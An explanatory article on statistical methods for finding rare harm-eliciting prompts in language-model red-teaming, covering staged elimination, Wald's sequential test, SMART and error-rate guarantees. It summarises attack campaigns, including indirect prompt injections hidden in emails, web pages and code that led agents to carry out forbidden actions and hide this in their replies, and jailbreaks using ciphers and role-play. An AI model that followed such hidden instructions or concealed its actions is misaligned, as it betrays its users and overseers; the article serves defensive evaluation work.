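# Staged elimination of benign prompts: finding rare harmful outputs in LLM red-teaming with controlled false-positive and missed-discovery rates

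## What does a search for rare failures in a large prompt set have to find?

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for ways to make a system fail. For AI, the glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled setting and together with the developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI red teams often look for inputs that bring out undesirable behaviour. Searching for such inputs is much of the work with language models, the programs behind chatbots.

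A red team may hold 100,000 prompts, of which perhaps 100 make the model produce harmful output, and it wants to find those 100. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, likened this kind of search to finding a needle in a haystack. One approach is staged elimination, in which the team runs a few tests on every prompt, drops those that look clearly benign, reports those that look clearly harmful, and uses its remaining tests on the rest. The best-developed procedure of this kind, SMART, comes from statistics. Wang, Gang and Sun (2024), in *Sparse Recovery With Multiple Data Streams*, applied it to drug screening, A/B tests and images.

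### Draws, verdicts and the size of campaigns

A language model normally picks each next piece of text at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one draw (one sampled output) and a harmful answer on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each under varying temperatures and random seeds, and collected 70,080 responses. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts changed label at least once between refusal, partial answer and compliance. At the highest temperature, a single draw from Llama 3.1 8B matched the label from repeated sampling only 90.3% of the time. That much noise is tolerable in a benchmark average but not in a search for one prompt in a thousand.

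A million draws are too many to read by hand, so a judge labels each output harmful or safe. The judge is a classifier or a second language model, and its label on one draw is called the verdict. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark in which several specialised language models judge together and people rate a small share of the responses as a check. This approach assumes that the team can define harm in advance. Casper and colleagues object that models often fail in ways nobody defined beforehand, and a judge built for one sort of harm may well miss another.

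Red-teaming campaigns have grown large. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents (models that act through software tools) by hiding instructions in emails, web pages and code. For most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out the forbidden action and a language model judged that the agent's final reply kept the attack hidden. The participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. They submitted only 67,634 of those attempts for judging, and 12.8% of the judged attempts succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) documents an earlier contest with about 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 policy violations across 22 models.

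In both contests, people chose their own attacks and tried them where they expected to succeed. Fixed prompt sets can give much lower failure rates. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran 7,826 harmful requests through six kinds of static disguise, such as ciphers and role-play templates, for a total of 46,956 attempts per model. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 gave 80 confirmed harmful answers (0.17%) and its Fable 5 gave 17 (0.04%). A hypothetical set with 100 failures in 100,000 prompts has a rate between these two, at 0.1%. Failures can be even rarer against a well-defended system. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) count 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 red-teaming queries. They count an attack as a vulnerability if it worked on more than five of eight target questions, so the ratio isn't the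 share of prompts that failed.

### Three aims that need different statistics

The search aims to list the failing prompts in a fixed set. Each prompt has a harm probability, the chance that one sampled response to it is truly harmful. A prompt is failing if its harm probability exceeds a threshold the team has stated, and benign otherwise. The failing share, π, is the proportion of prompts in the set that are failing.

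Estimating how often a model fails is in one respect easier than finding the prompts that make it fail. A random sample of 10,000 prompts from the imagined set would contain about ten failing ones, which is enough for a rough estimate of π but leaves some 90 failing prompts unidentified. To estimate how often the model will misbehave in use, the prompts also have to resemble real traffic, which a red team's collection does not. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) makes this kind of estimate by simulating the deployment itself. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in six of nine categories of disallowed content, the simulated rates were closer to the later real ones than estimates from deliberately challenging prompts were. In the worst miss, a behaviour was 21 times as common as predicted.

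Other teams want attacks that nobody has written yet. Zhang, Lv and colleagues built CART at Microsoft to find them (*CART*, 2026). In each round, a Challenger model writes a test, a Target model answers it, and a Judge model scores the answer. CART uses the scores to choose what to test next. For each risk category with *n* tests and *f* failures so far, it draws a random number from a Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1) distribution, then favours the category with the highest number. Categories with high failure rates tend to draw the highest number, but those with few tests have wide distributions and sometimes draw it too. With budgets of 1,000 to 3,200 rounds per run, CART found more failures than plain replay of stored prompts on every model that had a baseline.

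Zhang and colleagues warn against treating those failure rates as prevalence. In one of their experiments, they kept the Target fixed (the model Kimi K2.6) and tried seven different models as the Challenger. The average failure rate ranged from 12.7% to 57.8% depending on the Challenger, so the spread comes mostly from the search. The loop also doesn't work through a fixed list of prompts, so nobody can count the failures it missed.

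*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that the line between automated red-teaming and safety benchmarking has blurred, and that both report an "attack success rate". That rate is the wrong summary for a fixed list, which should be judged by how much of it is wrong and how much is missing from it.

### Two error rates for a list

Wang and colleagues define one error rate for each of those questions. In the language of prompts, the false-positive rate (FPR) and the missed-discovery rate (MDR) are

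$$\text{FPR} = \frac{E[\text{benign prompts reported}]}{E[\text{prompts reported}]} \qquad \text{MDR} = \frac{E[\text{failing prompts not reported}]}{E[\text{failing prompts}]}$$

where *E* stands for the expected number, the average over many imagined repetitions of the campaign. A single campaign can come out better or worse. The team sets a ceiling on each rate beforehand, α for the FPR and γ for the MDR.

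Suppose the team reports 100 prompts from the imagined set, and 90 of them are true failures. If these counts equal their expected values, a small table can summarize the whole campaign.

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failing | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 10 | 99,890 | 99,900 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The FPR and the MDR are both 10/100, or 10%. Neither rate means much alone. A team can get an MDR of zero by reporting every prompt, but its FPR is then 99.9%. A team that reports nothing makes no false reports but misses every failure. Accuracy is misleading here, because the team that reports nothing is right about 99.9% of the prompts.

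In medicine and machine learning, "false-positive rate" usually means the share of harmless cases that a test flags, which in the table is 10 out of 99,900, or 0.01%. Wang and colleagues instead use the term for the share of reported cases that are harmless, which they note statisticians also call the marginal false discovery rate.

The difference matters once a judge labels the outputs. Suppose the judge's false-alarm rate, the share of harmless outputs it labels harmful, is 2%. The team takes one draw per prompt and reports whatever the judge flags. For simplicity, assume that benign prompts never produce harm, failing prompts produce it on every draw, and the judge catches all of it. The team then reports all 100 failing prompts along with 2% of the 99,900 benign ones, which is 1,998 false reports. The FPR is 1,998/2,098, or 95%. Reducing it to 10% with one draw per prompt would require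 a judge that raises only about one false alarm per 9,000 harmless outputs.

*Agentic Security* (2026) works through the same effect for AI systems that look for security holes. If 5% of candidate findings are real, and a detector flags 90% of the real ones and 30% of the others, only 14% of the flagged findings are real. Adding a second judge that sees only the flagged findings, and passes 85% of the real ones and 10% of the others, raises that share to 57%, provided that the detector and the judge make their mistakes independently. If only one in a thousand candidates were real, about 2.5% of the findings that passed both stages would be real.

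### Few failing prompts, few harmful draws

More draws can replace a second judge. In the example with the 2% false-alarm rate, the team can draw again on only the 2,098 flagged prompts and keep those that the judge flags again. About 40 benign prompts remain, along with the 100 failing ones. A third draw on these 140 leaves, on average, fewer than one benign prompt. The three rounds use about 102,000 draws in total, compared with 300,000 for three draws on every prompt.

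That result is too optimistic because it relies on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the judge's mistakes on a prompt don't repeat from draw to draw. The second is that a failing prompt produces harm on every draw, but harmful draws can be rare even on a failing prompt. If each of the 100 failing prompts has a 20% chance of producing harm on a draw, a rule that drops every prompt after one safe verdict loses about 80 of them in the first round.

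The share of prompts that can fail and how often each one fails can vary independently. Suppose two prompt sets of the same size each contain 100 failing prompts. If those prompts produce harm on half of all draws, the first harmful output on each takes two draws on average. If they produce it once in 1,000 draws, it takes 1,000. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, similarly separate the distribution of inputs that elicit harm from the distribution of outputs on any one input, and say that most evaluations focus on the inputs. They drew 10,000 outputs for each of 313 harmful requests from each of five models. With a single output per request, generated without randomness, Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully on 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 draws per request, it gave at least one harmful answer on 74.0% of them.

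Some of that rise could be judge error, because 10,000 draws give a judge 10,000 chances to raise a false alarm. Judge error is unlikely to explain most of it, since the same judge found a harmful output on only 17.9% of the requests when the model was Olmo-3-7B. Elementary probability also predicts a rise. If each independent draw is harmful with probability ρ, the chance of at least one harmful output in *N* draws is 1 − (1 − ρ)^*N* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026, *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*). When ρ is 1%, that chance is 1% for one draw and 63% for 100. So we learn little about how often a prompt fails from seeing at least one harmful output in 100 draws. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which sampled 100 answers to each of 50 requests, states that its best-of-100 success rate does not estimate the per-response probability. A prompt with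 any harm probability above zero will fail eventually, so the definition of a failing prompt needs a threshold.

A failing prompt may produce harmful output only rarely, so a team needs to test it many times, but giving every prompt the same number of draws is wasteful when few prompts fail. At a harm probability of 20%, a failing prompt has a 33% chance of showing no harm in five draws and about a 1% chance of showing none in 20. Twenty draws on every prompt would therefore expose nearly all the failing prompts, but would require two million draws. Benign prompts would account for 1,998,000 of them, and on most of these prompts the later draws would only repeat the earlier results.

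So the team has to stop testing most prompts early, and each early stop risks dropping a failing prompt because it rests on little evidence. If the team drops every prompt that produces no harmful output in five draws, it loses about 33 of the 100 failing prompts, more than three times what an MDR ceiling of 10% allows. Later stages can't recover them, because decisions are final in the design of Wang and colleagues. This limits the amount of testing and keeps the procedure simple, but they conclude that the MDR has to stay small at every stage. Small losses also add up, so four stages that each drop 3% of the remaining failing prompts lose 11.5% of the original failing prompts in total.

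False reports are easier to correct than missed failures, because someone will normally read a reported output before acting on it, while a dropped prompt is not sampled or reviewed again. Franco's campaign had this asymmetry. A fast scorer flagged apparent successes during the attacks, and a panel of five judge models then reviewed the flagged attempts, rejecting 84.5% of them in one case. The panel did not review the attempts that the scorer left unflagged, so it could correct false alarms but not misses, and Franco therefore presents the published rates as lower bounds.

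## How does the staged procedure decide which prompts to drop?

At every stage, the team uses the verdicts so far to decide whether to drop a prompt, report it or sample more outputs from it. The standard rule for such decisions comes from manufacturing, where inspectors wanted to judge a batch of goods without testing more items than necessary. Wald published the rule in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

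*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten language model benchmarks, describes existing methods that stop testing once a score or a difference between two models is precise enough, and others that concentrate the tests on the models most likely to win. Most of these methods return a score or a winner, but a red team needs a separate decision on each of its 100,000 prompts. It's easiest to explain the procedure for one prompt first.

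### Wald's test for a single prompt

Wald's test chooses between two fully specified hypotheses. Suppose the team knows that the judge gives harmful verdicts on 50% of draws from a failing prompt and on 2% of draws from a benign one. (The 2% could be the judge's false alarms.) The likelihood ratio, L, is how much more probable the verdicts on a prompt are if it is failing than if it is benign:

$$L = \frac{P(\text{verdicts} \mid \text{failing})}{P(\text{verdicts} \mid \text{benign})}$$

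L starts at 1. If the draws are independent, each verdict multiplies L by a fixed factor. A safe verdict has probability 0.5 on a failing prompt and 0.98 on a benign one, so it multiplies L by 0.5/0.98, or about 0.51. A harmful verdict multiplies L by 0.5/0.02, or 25.

The tester keeps drawing while L stays between a lower and an upper bar. Let α′ be the chance of calling a benign prompt failing, and γ′ the chance of calling a failing prompt benign. Wald's approximate bars are

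$$\text{benign if } L \le \frac{\gamma'}{1-\alpha'} \qquad\qquad \text{failing if } L \ge \frac{1-\gamma'}{\alpha'}$$

*Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved that this test needs the fewest observations on average among all tests with error rates at least as low, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

*AgentAssay* (2026) uses the test to check whether an AI agent has got worse after a change. In one example, the agent should pass 90% of its runs, and the tester wants to know if the rate has fallen to 80%. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, a fixed-size test needs about 109 runs. In Wald's test, each failed run doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of a decline, and each passed run multiplies it by 8/9. The thresholds are 18 and about 0.105, so five failures in a row are enough to declare a decline and 20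 passes in a row are enough to clear the agent.

Running the same test separately on every prompt in a large set produces too many false reports. If the team sets both α′ and γ′ to 10%, the bars are at 1/9 and 9. A harmful verdict on either of the first two draws is then enough to report a prompt, and about 4% of benign prompts get such a verdict. With 99,900 benign prompts, that is about 3,960 false reports. Even if the team found all 100 failing prompts, its FPR would be over 97%.

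As with the judge's 2% false-alarm rate earlier, α′ limits the share of benign prompts that the team reports, not the FPR, so the upper bar must depend on π, the share of prompts that fail.

### Dropping half the field at a time

Statisticians looking for rare signals in large sets have also used much cruder rules. In *Distilled Sensing*, Haupt, Castro and Nowak (2010) assume that each item gives noisy numerical readings, centred on zero for uninteresting items and on some positive value for signals. They measure every item roughly, discard those with a reading below zero, and measure the rest again. Pure noise is negative half the time, so each round removes about half of the remaining uninteresting items. Each round is therefore about half the size of the one before, and the total number of measurements is roughly twice the number of items.

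The readings can also improve as items are dropped. If each round gets slightly more than half the previous round's budget but has only half as many items to measure, the budget per item rises. Haupt and colleagues' formula gives six rounds for 100,000 items. The final list contains the surviving items whose last reading clears a fixed cutoff.

*Sequential Analysis in High-Dimensional Multiple Testing and Sparse Recovery* (Malloy and Nowak, 2011) extended the idea to other kinds of data. Its procedure, sequential thresholding, takes fresh measurements of each remaining item and drops the item if the result is below the median for an uninteresting one. *Sequential Testing for Sparse Recovery* (Malloy and Nowak, 2012) gives a more general version, which lets the user drop more than half in each round and takes more measurements per item in later rounds.

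Sequential thresholding is attractive because the user needs to know so little. Wald's test requires the distribution of readings for both kinds of item, but with sequential thresholding the user only needs to know how uninteresting items behave and which direction counts as evidence of a signal. Malloy and Nowak give the example of the search for extraterrestrial radio signals, where nobody can describe the signal in advance. Roughly speaking, the researchers test a star at one frequency up to five times and move on at the first reading below a threshold. If all five readings are above it, a person investigates.

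A red team is in a similar position when it knows how often its judge raises false alarms but not how often a failing prompt fails. But yes/no verdicts don't divide evenly in half. With one draw per prompt, the smallest possible cut is to drop every prompt that got a safe verdict, which removes 98% of the benign prompts and half of the failing ones. With four draws, the team can drop only the prompts for which all four verdicts were safe, which removes 92% of the benign prompts and 6.25% of the failing ones.

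If the team repeats this four-draw cut with fresh draws each time, after four rounds about four of the 99,900 benign prompts remain, but only 77 of the 100 failing prompts do. The MDR is 23%, more than twice a 10% ceiling. Taking more draws in later rounds would reduce the loss but would take more compute.

Much of this loss comes from ignoring verdicts from earlier rounds. A failing prompt might get four harmful verdicts in the first round and four safe ones in the second, so the team drops it. Yet all eight verdicts together give an L of about 26,000, which is overwhelming evidence that the prompt is failing. Malloy and Nowak describe their method as "a truncated SPRT without memory" (SPRT is the usual abbreviation for Wald's test). Distilled sensing has no memory either. Neither method can stop testing an obvious failure early, so it goes through every round like any other survivor.

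### One probability for each prompt

SMART (simultaneous multistage adaptive ranking and thresholding) keeps all the verdicts and can stop in either direction. For every prompt, Wang and colleagues combine L with the failing share to get the benign probability, T, which is the probability that the prompt is benign given all the verdicts on it so far:

$$T = \frac{1-\pi}{(1-\pi) + \pi L}$$

The example for the rest of this section has 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are failing, so π is 0.001. The ceilings on the FPR and the MDR are both 10%, and the judge gives harmful verdicts at the rates above, 50% for failing prompts and 2% for benign ones. Before any draws, T is 0.999 for every prompt. One harmful verdict lowers it only to 0.976, because benign prompts are so common that they produce most of the first harmful verdicts. A second consecutive harmful verdict lowers T to 0.615, and a third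 lowers it to 0.060.

The procedure compares T with two thresholds:

$$\text{report if } T \le \alpha \qquad\qquad \text{drop if } T \ge \frac{1-\pi}{\pi\gamma + 1-\pi}$$

The first lets the team report a prompt once the chance that it is benign is no more than α. The second is the benign share of the pile the team would have if it dropped every benign prompt and exactly the permitted share γ of the failing ones. In the example, that pile holds 99,900 benign prompts and 10 failing ones, so the dropping threshold is 99,900/99,910, or about 0.9999. It has to be this close to 1 because T starts at 0.999, and a pile with that benign share would contain failing prompts at the same rate as the original set.

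The most direct way to use these thresholds is to apply them to each prompt on its own evidence, which is the simple rule. It amounts to a version of Wald's test with new bars. To find the lower bar, put the formula for T into the dropping condition. Both fractions have 1 − π on top, so the condition holds exactly when the denominator on the left is no larger than the one on the right:

$$(1-\pi) + \pi L \le \pi\gamma + (1-\pi) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad L \le \gamma$$

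The failing share cancels out. For the upper bar, T ≤ α means that 1 − π ≤ α(1 − π) + απL, and solving for L gives

$$L \ge \frac{(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}{\pi\alpha}$$

In the example, the upper bar is 999 × 9, or 8,991. The odds that a random prompt is benign are 999 to 1, and the evidence has to overcome those odds before the team can believe that the prompt is failing at all. The factor of 9 is the margin for an FPR of 10%. Compared with the naive use of Wald's test, the lower bar drops only slightly, from 0.11 to 0.1, but the upper bar is about a thousand times as high.

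### The simple rule at work

A prompt whose verdicts are all safe has an L of 0.133 after three draws and 0.068 after four, so the simple rule drops it at the fourth draw. A prompt whose verdicts are all harmful has an L of 625 after two draws and 15,625 after three, so the rule reports it at the third draw.

Prompts with mixed verdicts take longer to decide. Three harmful verdicts and one safe one give an L of about 7,970, just short of the bar, so the prompt needs a fourth harmful verdict. A prompt with one harmful verdict among its first four needs nine safe ones in total, and therefore at least ten draws, before the team can drop it. Such a prompt is usually benign, since a benign prompt has about an 8% chance of at least one harmful verdict in four draws.

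These bars assume that the team knows how failing prompts behave. Malloy and Nowak warn that if the tester overestimates the strength of a Gaussian signal by a factor of two, the evidence on a true signal drifts neither up nor down, and Wald's test can run for an arbitrarily long time. With the factors 0.51 and 25, the evidence also has no drift for a prompt that gives harmful verdicts on about 17% of draws. If the true rate is 10%, the evidence drifts toward benign, and the prompt has a 66% chance of being dropped after four draws. In practice the team also has to estimate π, which Wang and colleagues do from the first stage of data.

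When the assumptions do hold, the simple rule is more conservative than necessary. In the example, it eventually drops 6.7 of the 100 failing prompts on average, although the ceiling allows 10. It reports the other 93 or so along with about three benign prompts, for an FPR of 3.2%, well below the 10% ceiling.

The cause is overshooting. Wald's approximations treat L as if it landed exactly on a bar, but L moves in jumps and usually lands beyond it. The prompts that the team drops after four safe verdicts have an L of 0.068, when 0.1 would have been enough. *Multistage Adaptive Testing of Sparse Signals* (Wang and Sun, 2017), an early version of the SMART paper, reports that the simple rule's actual error rates in simulations are often only half of the permitted ones. To reach these lower rates, the team makes extra draws on prompts that it could already have decided. The jumps matter most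 when the team tests most items only once or twice, as a staged search tries to do.

### Deciding in groups

SMART uses this leftover allowance by deciding on prompts in groups. Wang and colleagues give an example with an α of 0.05 and four values of T at one stage: 0.01, 0.055, 0.07 and 0.10. The simple rule reports only the first prompt, because the other values are above 0.05. The pooled rule compares the average of a group with α, so it reports the first three prompts, whose values average 0.045. Adding the fourth would raise the average to 0.059, so that prompt has to wait for another draw.

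Wang and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. The first prompt is better than it has to be by 0.04, which adds that much to the knapsack's capacity. The second prompt takes up 0.005 and the third 0.02, which leaves 0.015. The fourth would take up 0.05, so it doesn't fit.

With the pooled rule, each stage of SMART has the following steps.

1. Compute T for every prompt still under test and sort the prompts from the lowest T to the highest.
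2. Start at the low end and take in one prompt after another for as long as the average T of those taken is at most α. Report these prompts.
3. Start at the high end and take in one prompt after another for as long as the average T of those taken is at least (1 − π)/(πγ + 1 − π). Drop these prompts.
4. Draw again on every prompt that remains, multiply its L by the factor for the new verdict, and return to the first step. Stop when no prompts remain.

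The ceiling α applies to the average across the reported prompts, so a single prompt can exceed it. In the small example, the third prompt has a 7% chance of being benign, although α is 5%. Anyone who relies on one of the weaker entries should look at its own T.

The pooled rule also changes how the team has to organise the work. Under the simple rule, one worker can test a prompt until L crosses a bar and then go on to the next. Malloy and Nowak call this "scanning" and point out that sequential thresholding allows it too. Under the pooled rule, the team needs the current T of every prompt under test before it can decide about any of them, so it has to work through the set in rounds. Prompts still finish at different times. *Sequential Multiple Testing* (2026) contrasts designs of this kind with those that stop testing all items at the same time.

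According to Wang and colleagues, SMART works in essentially the same way if each stage takes several samples per prompt instead of one, provided that the team fixes the number in advance. Letting the data determine the number is a much harder problem.

In the running example, no prompt can be dropped before the fourth draw, so it would be natural to make the first four draws in one batch. After those draws, on average, about six prompts have four harmful verdicts (T = 0.003), and 28 have three harmful verdicts and one safe one (T = 0.111). The simple rule reports only the six prompts with four harmful verdicts. The pooled rule reports all 34, because their average T is 0.092. About three of the 34 are benign.

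### When thousands of prompts are tied

Pooling creates a problem for dropping prompts that doesn't arise in the published examples. Suppose the team makes one draw per stage. No prompt qualifies for dropping through the third stage, because even a prompt with three safe verdicts has a T slightly below the threshold. By then, about 13 prompts have given three harmful verdicts, and the team reports them. After the fourth draw, the remaining prompts fall into only four groups, and the table gives the expected number in each.

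| Harmful verdicts in four draws | Benign prompts | Failing prompts | T |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 92,145 | 6.25 | 0.99993 |
| 1 | 7,522 | 25 | 0.9967 |
| 2 | 230 | 37.5 | 0.860 |
| 3 | 2 | 18.75 | 0.111 |

The simple rule drops the first group and keeps the other three. The pooled rule can drop more. At the dropping threshold of 0.9999, the team may lose about one failing prompt for every 9,991 that it drops. Dropping the 92,151 prompts in the first group therefore allows for a loss of 9.2 failing prompts, but the group contains only 6.25, which leaves slack of about 3.0.

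The team can use this slack to drop about 925 of the 7,547 prompts with one harmful verdict before the next stage of testing. About one prompt in 302 in this second group is failing, so the expected loss at this stage rises to 9.3 failing prompts, close to the ceiling of 10.

The ranking can't determine which 925 prompts to drop, because all 7,547 prompts in the second group have one harmful verdict and three safe ones, and therefore the same T. The published algorithm first counts how many prompts it can drop, which gives the right number. It then takes the T of the last prompt in that count as a cutoff and drops every prompt whose T is at least as high. Because of the tie, this removes the whole second group. The team loses the 25 failing prompts in that group as well as the 6.25 in the first, or about 31 of the 100 failing prompts after four draws. This is three times what the ceiling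 allows, and no later stage can recover them.

The same thing can happen at the other end of the ranking. At the fifth stage, about nine prompts have four harmful verdicts and one safe one, with a T of 0.005. Because this is well below the 10% ceiling, the team can also report about nine of the 35 prompts that have three harmful verdicts and two safe ones, with a T of 0.197, without exceeding the ceiling. If the team instead reports every prompt at the cutoff, it includes all 35, and about seven of the 44 prompts reported at that stage are benign, or 16%. The team can at least correct false reports later.

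This is consistent with what Wang and colleagues proved. Their model assumes Gaussian measurement noise, so readings can take any real value and the probability that two items have exactly the same T is zero. The count and the cutoff then always pick out the same items. *Two-stage Adaptive Testing of Large-scale Mediation Hypotheses* (2026) relies on a similar condition in its proof for a different two-stage procedure, where ties involving items without an effect have probability zero in the limit of large samples. Verdicts that can only be "harmful" or "safe" break this condition at every stage.

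The smallest fix is to break ties at random. The team keeps the count from the published algorithm, ignores the cutoff, and randomly chooses 925 of the 7,547 tied prompts. Every tied prompt has the same probability of being a failing prompt, so the expected loss is the same whichever ones the team chooses, and the average T of the dropped prompts stays above the threshold.

Statisticians have long had mixed feelings about such randomised decisions. *Multiple Test Functions and Adjusted p-Values for Test Statistics with Discrete Distributions* (2014) explains that, with discrete data, a randomised test can match its target error rate exactly, even when the ordinary versions can't. It adds that some regard the method as impractical, because the decision may depend on a random number unrelated to the data. This objection seems weaker in red-teaming than in a clinical trial, because the team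 makes thousands of decisions at once, cares about the list as a whole, and can store the random seed so that others can reproduce the choice.

A team that doesn't want to choose among tied prompts at random could instead drop a tied group only if the whole group fits within the allowance. This is safe, but at the fourth stage it gives the same result as the simple rule and leaves the remaining allowance of three failing prompts unused.

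*Test statistics and p-values* (2017) recommends breaking ties with a second statistic instead of random numbers. The second statistic is used only to order cases that are equal on the main one. For a red team, it could be a finer score from the judge. The team would then drop the 925 tied prompts whose outputs had the lowest harm scores. If low scores do go with benign prompts, this loses fewer failing prompts than a random choice would. The second statistic should differ enough from the first, however. In one of the paper's examples, a tie-breaker did poorly because it was built in much the same way as the statistic before it.

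If the judge can give a graded score, the team could also use it from the start. A yes/no verdict is the same for an output that barely crosses the line and for a complete set of instructions for making a weapon. With scores, each draw multiplies L by the probability of that score on a failing prompt divided by its probability on a benign one, so a blatant output changes L much more than a borderline one. The formula for T stays the same, and Wang and colleagues say their theorems for known T hold without assuming a particular family of distributions. Learning the two score distributions is harder than learning the two rates that yes/no verdicts require, and Wang and colleagues' estimation method would need adapting because it is for Gaussian noise.

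Scores don't have to remove every tie. A judge that scores from 1 to 10 will probably give most harmless outputs a 1, so tens of thousands of prompts will have identical records. Those ties cause no problem if the whole group qualifies for dropping, as the 92,151 prompts with four safe verdicts do. Ties matter only in the group where the allowance runs out. Finer scores will probably make that group much smaller, and the team can still draw lots within it.

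## What do the two error guarantees promise, and why do they hold?

Wang and colleagues prove that the simple rule and the pooled rule both keep the error rates under the ceilings the team has set. Proposition 4 in their paper covers the simple rule and Theorem 6 covers SMART, with the same conclusion:

$$\text{FPR} \le \alpha \qquad\qquad \text{MDR} \le \gamma$$

Both guarantees are for an ideal version of the procedure, in which T is exact. The team must know π and how often failing and benign prompts each get a harmful verdict. The prompts must be independent, meaning that one prompt's status and verdicts carry no information about another prompt. A prompt's chance of a harmful verdict must stay the same from draw to draw, so the team can't update the model partway through. The team must also keep testing until it has dropped or reported every prompt, which will always happen eventually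 if failing and benign prompts get harmful verdicts at different rates.

The expected values in the two rates average over both which prompts are failing and which verdicts the prompts get. In the model, each prompt has probability π of being a failing one. If π = 0.001, a set of 100,000 prompts contains 100 failing ones on average, but the number varies between repetitions.

### Counting false reports by adding up T

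Imagine many repetitions of the campaign, and collect every prompt that the team reported when its T was 0.06. By the definition of T, 6% of these prompts are benign. Each reported prompt therefore adds its own T to the expected number of false reports:

$$E[\text{benign prompts reported}] = E\Big[\sum_{\text{reported}} T\Big] \le \alpha \, E[\text{prompts reported}]$$

Under the simple rule, every reported prompt has a T of at most α, so the sum of T over the reported prompts is at most α times their number. Under the pooled rule, some reported prompts have a T above α, but the average in each batch is at most α, so the same bound holds for each batch and for the total across all stages. Taking expectations and dividing by the expected number of reports gives FPR ≤ α.

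The guarantees still hold even though the team checks the verdicts after every stage and stops testing a prompt as soon as they look bad enough. Repeated checks invalidate many ordinary significance tests, but here T already accounts for every verdict the team has seen, and the decision to stop depends only on those verdicts. Breaking ties at random doesn't affect the guarantees either, because the random draw is unrelated to whether the prompt is failing.

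Independence matters more for the pooled rule than for the simple one. Under the simple rule, the decision on a prompt depends only on that prompt's verdicts, so the equation above holds even if the prompts are related. *Optimal control of false discovery criteria in the two-group model* (Heller and Rosset, 2019) gives a short proof of this for a fixed cutoff and a single round of data. Under the pooled rule, whether a prompt with a T of 0.111 is reported depends on the results for prompts near it in the ranking. The published proof of Theorem 6 treats the decision as a function of the prompt's own data, which isn't strictly true under the pooled rule. That step is still valid if the prompts are independent, because then the other prompts' verdicts don't change the probability that this one is benign.

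### Counting missed failures in the dropped pile

Wang and colleagues bound the MDR by limiting the share of failing prompts among the prompts the team drops. If that share is below some limit in every dropped batch, it is below the limit for all dropped prompts together, however many batches there are. If they limited the loss at each stage instead, the losses would add up over the stages.

In the running example, the dropping threshold allows at most one failing prompt for every 9,990 benign ones in the pile. There are 99,900 benign prompts in total, so the pile can contain at most ten of the 100 failing prompts, which is the 10% ceiling.

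The general proof is the same argument in symbols. Let *p* be the number of prompts, *M* the expected number of failing prompts that the team drops, and *B* the expected number of benign prompts that it drops. A dropped prompt adds 1 − T to *M*, and the average T in each dropped batch is at least (1 − π)/(πγ + 1 − π). The failing share of the pile is therefore at most πγ/(πγ + 1 − π), so the ratio of failing to benign prompts satisfies

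$$\frac{M}{B} \le \frac{\pi\gamma}{1-\pi}$$

The whole set contains *p*(1 − π) benign prompts on average, so *B* can't be larger than that. Substituting this limit gives *M* ≤ γπ*p*. Since π*p* is the expected number of failing prompts, the MDR is at most γ.

For the simple rule there is an even shorter argument, which goes back to Wald. The rule drops a prompt when L is at most γ. Let *s* stand for any sequence of verdicts that ends in a drop. By the definition of L, the sequence is L(*s*) times as probable on a failing prompt as on a benign one, so

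$$P(\text{drop} \mid \text{failing}) = \sum_s L(s)\,P(s \mid \text{benign}) \le \gamma \sum_s P(s \mid \text{benign}) \le \gamma$$

For example, a benign prompt has a 92.2% chance of producing four safe verdicts in a row, and L for that sequence is 0.068. Multiplying the two gives 6.25%, the chance that a failing prompt produces the same four verdicts.

This argument doesn't use π, so a team that follows the simple rule keeps its MDR bound even if its estimate of π is poor, as long as it is right about how failing and benign prompts behave. The FPR bound is less robust. Suppose the team in the running example assumes 100 failing prompts, but there are only ten. It still loses 6.7% of them on average and makes about three false reports, but it now finds only about nine failing prompts, so the FPR is 25% instead of 3.2%.

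### One campaign can exceed the ceiling

Both guarantees are about averages, but a team usually runs its campaign only once. With the simple rule, each failing prompt in the example has a 6.7% chance of being dropped. If exactly 100 prompts are failing, the binomial distribution gives about a 7% chance that the team drops more than ten of them. That chance would be about 42% if each failing prompt had a 10% chance of being dropped, which is what the ceiling allows. The simple rule's unused allowance therefore makes a bad campaign less likely, while SMART uses that allowance to save draws.

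SMART's published runs show this variation. In the drug-screening example, which combined real first measurements with simulated later ones, SMART missed 10.8% of the active compounds against a target of 10%. The percentages Wang and colleagues report correspond to four missed compounds out of 37. Missing three would have given 8.1%, so SMART could not have missed exactly 10%. In the image example, the target was 5% for both error rates. SMART missed 64 of 1,131 bright pixels (5.7%), and 72 of the 1,139 pixels it reported were false (6.3%). A 5% share would be 57 false pixels, with a standard deviation of about seven, so 72 is more than chance would usually give.

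*An Empirical Bayes Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Exceedance* (Basu, Saretto and colleagues, 2021) shows how weak an average guarantee can be for a single experiment. It applies a method that keeps the average share of false reports at 10% to 5,000 simulated experiments, each with 5,000 items. The share exceeded 10% in roughly half of the experiments.

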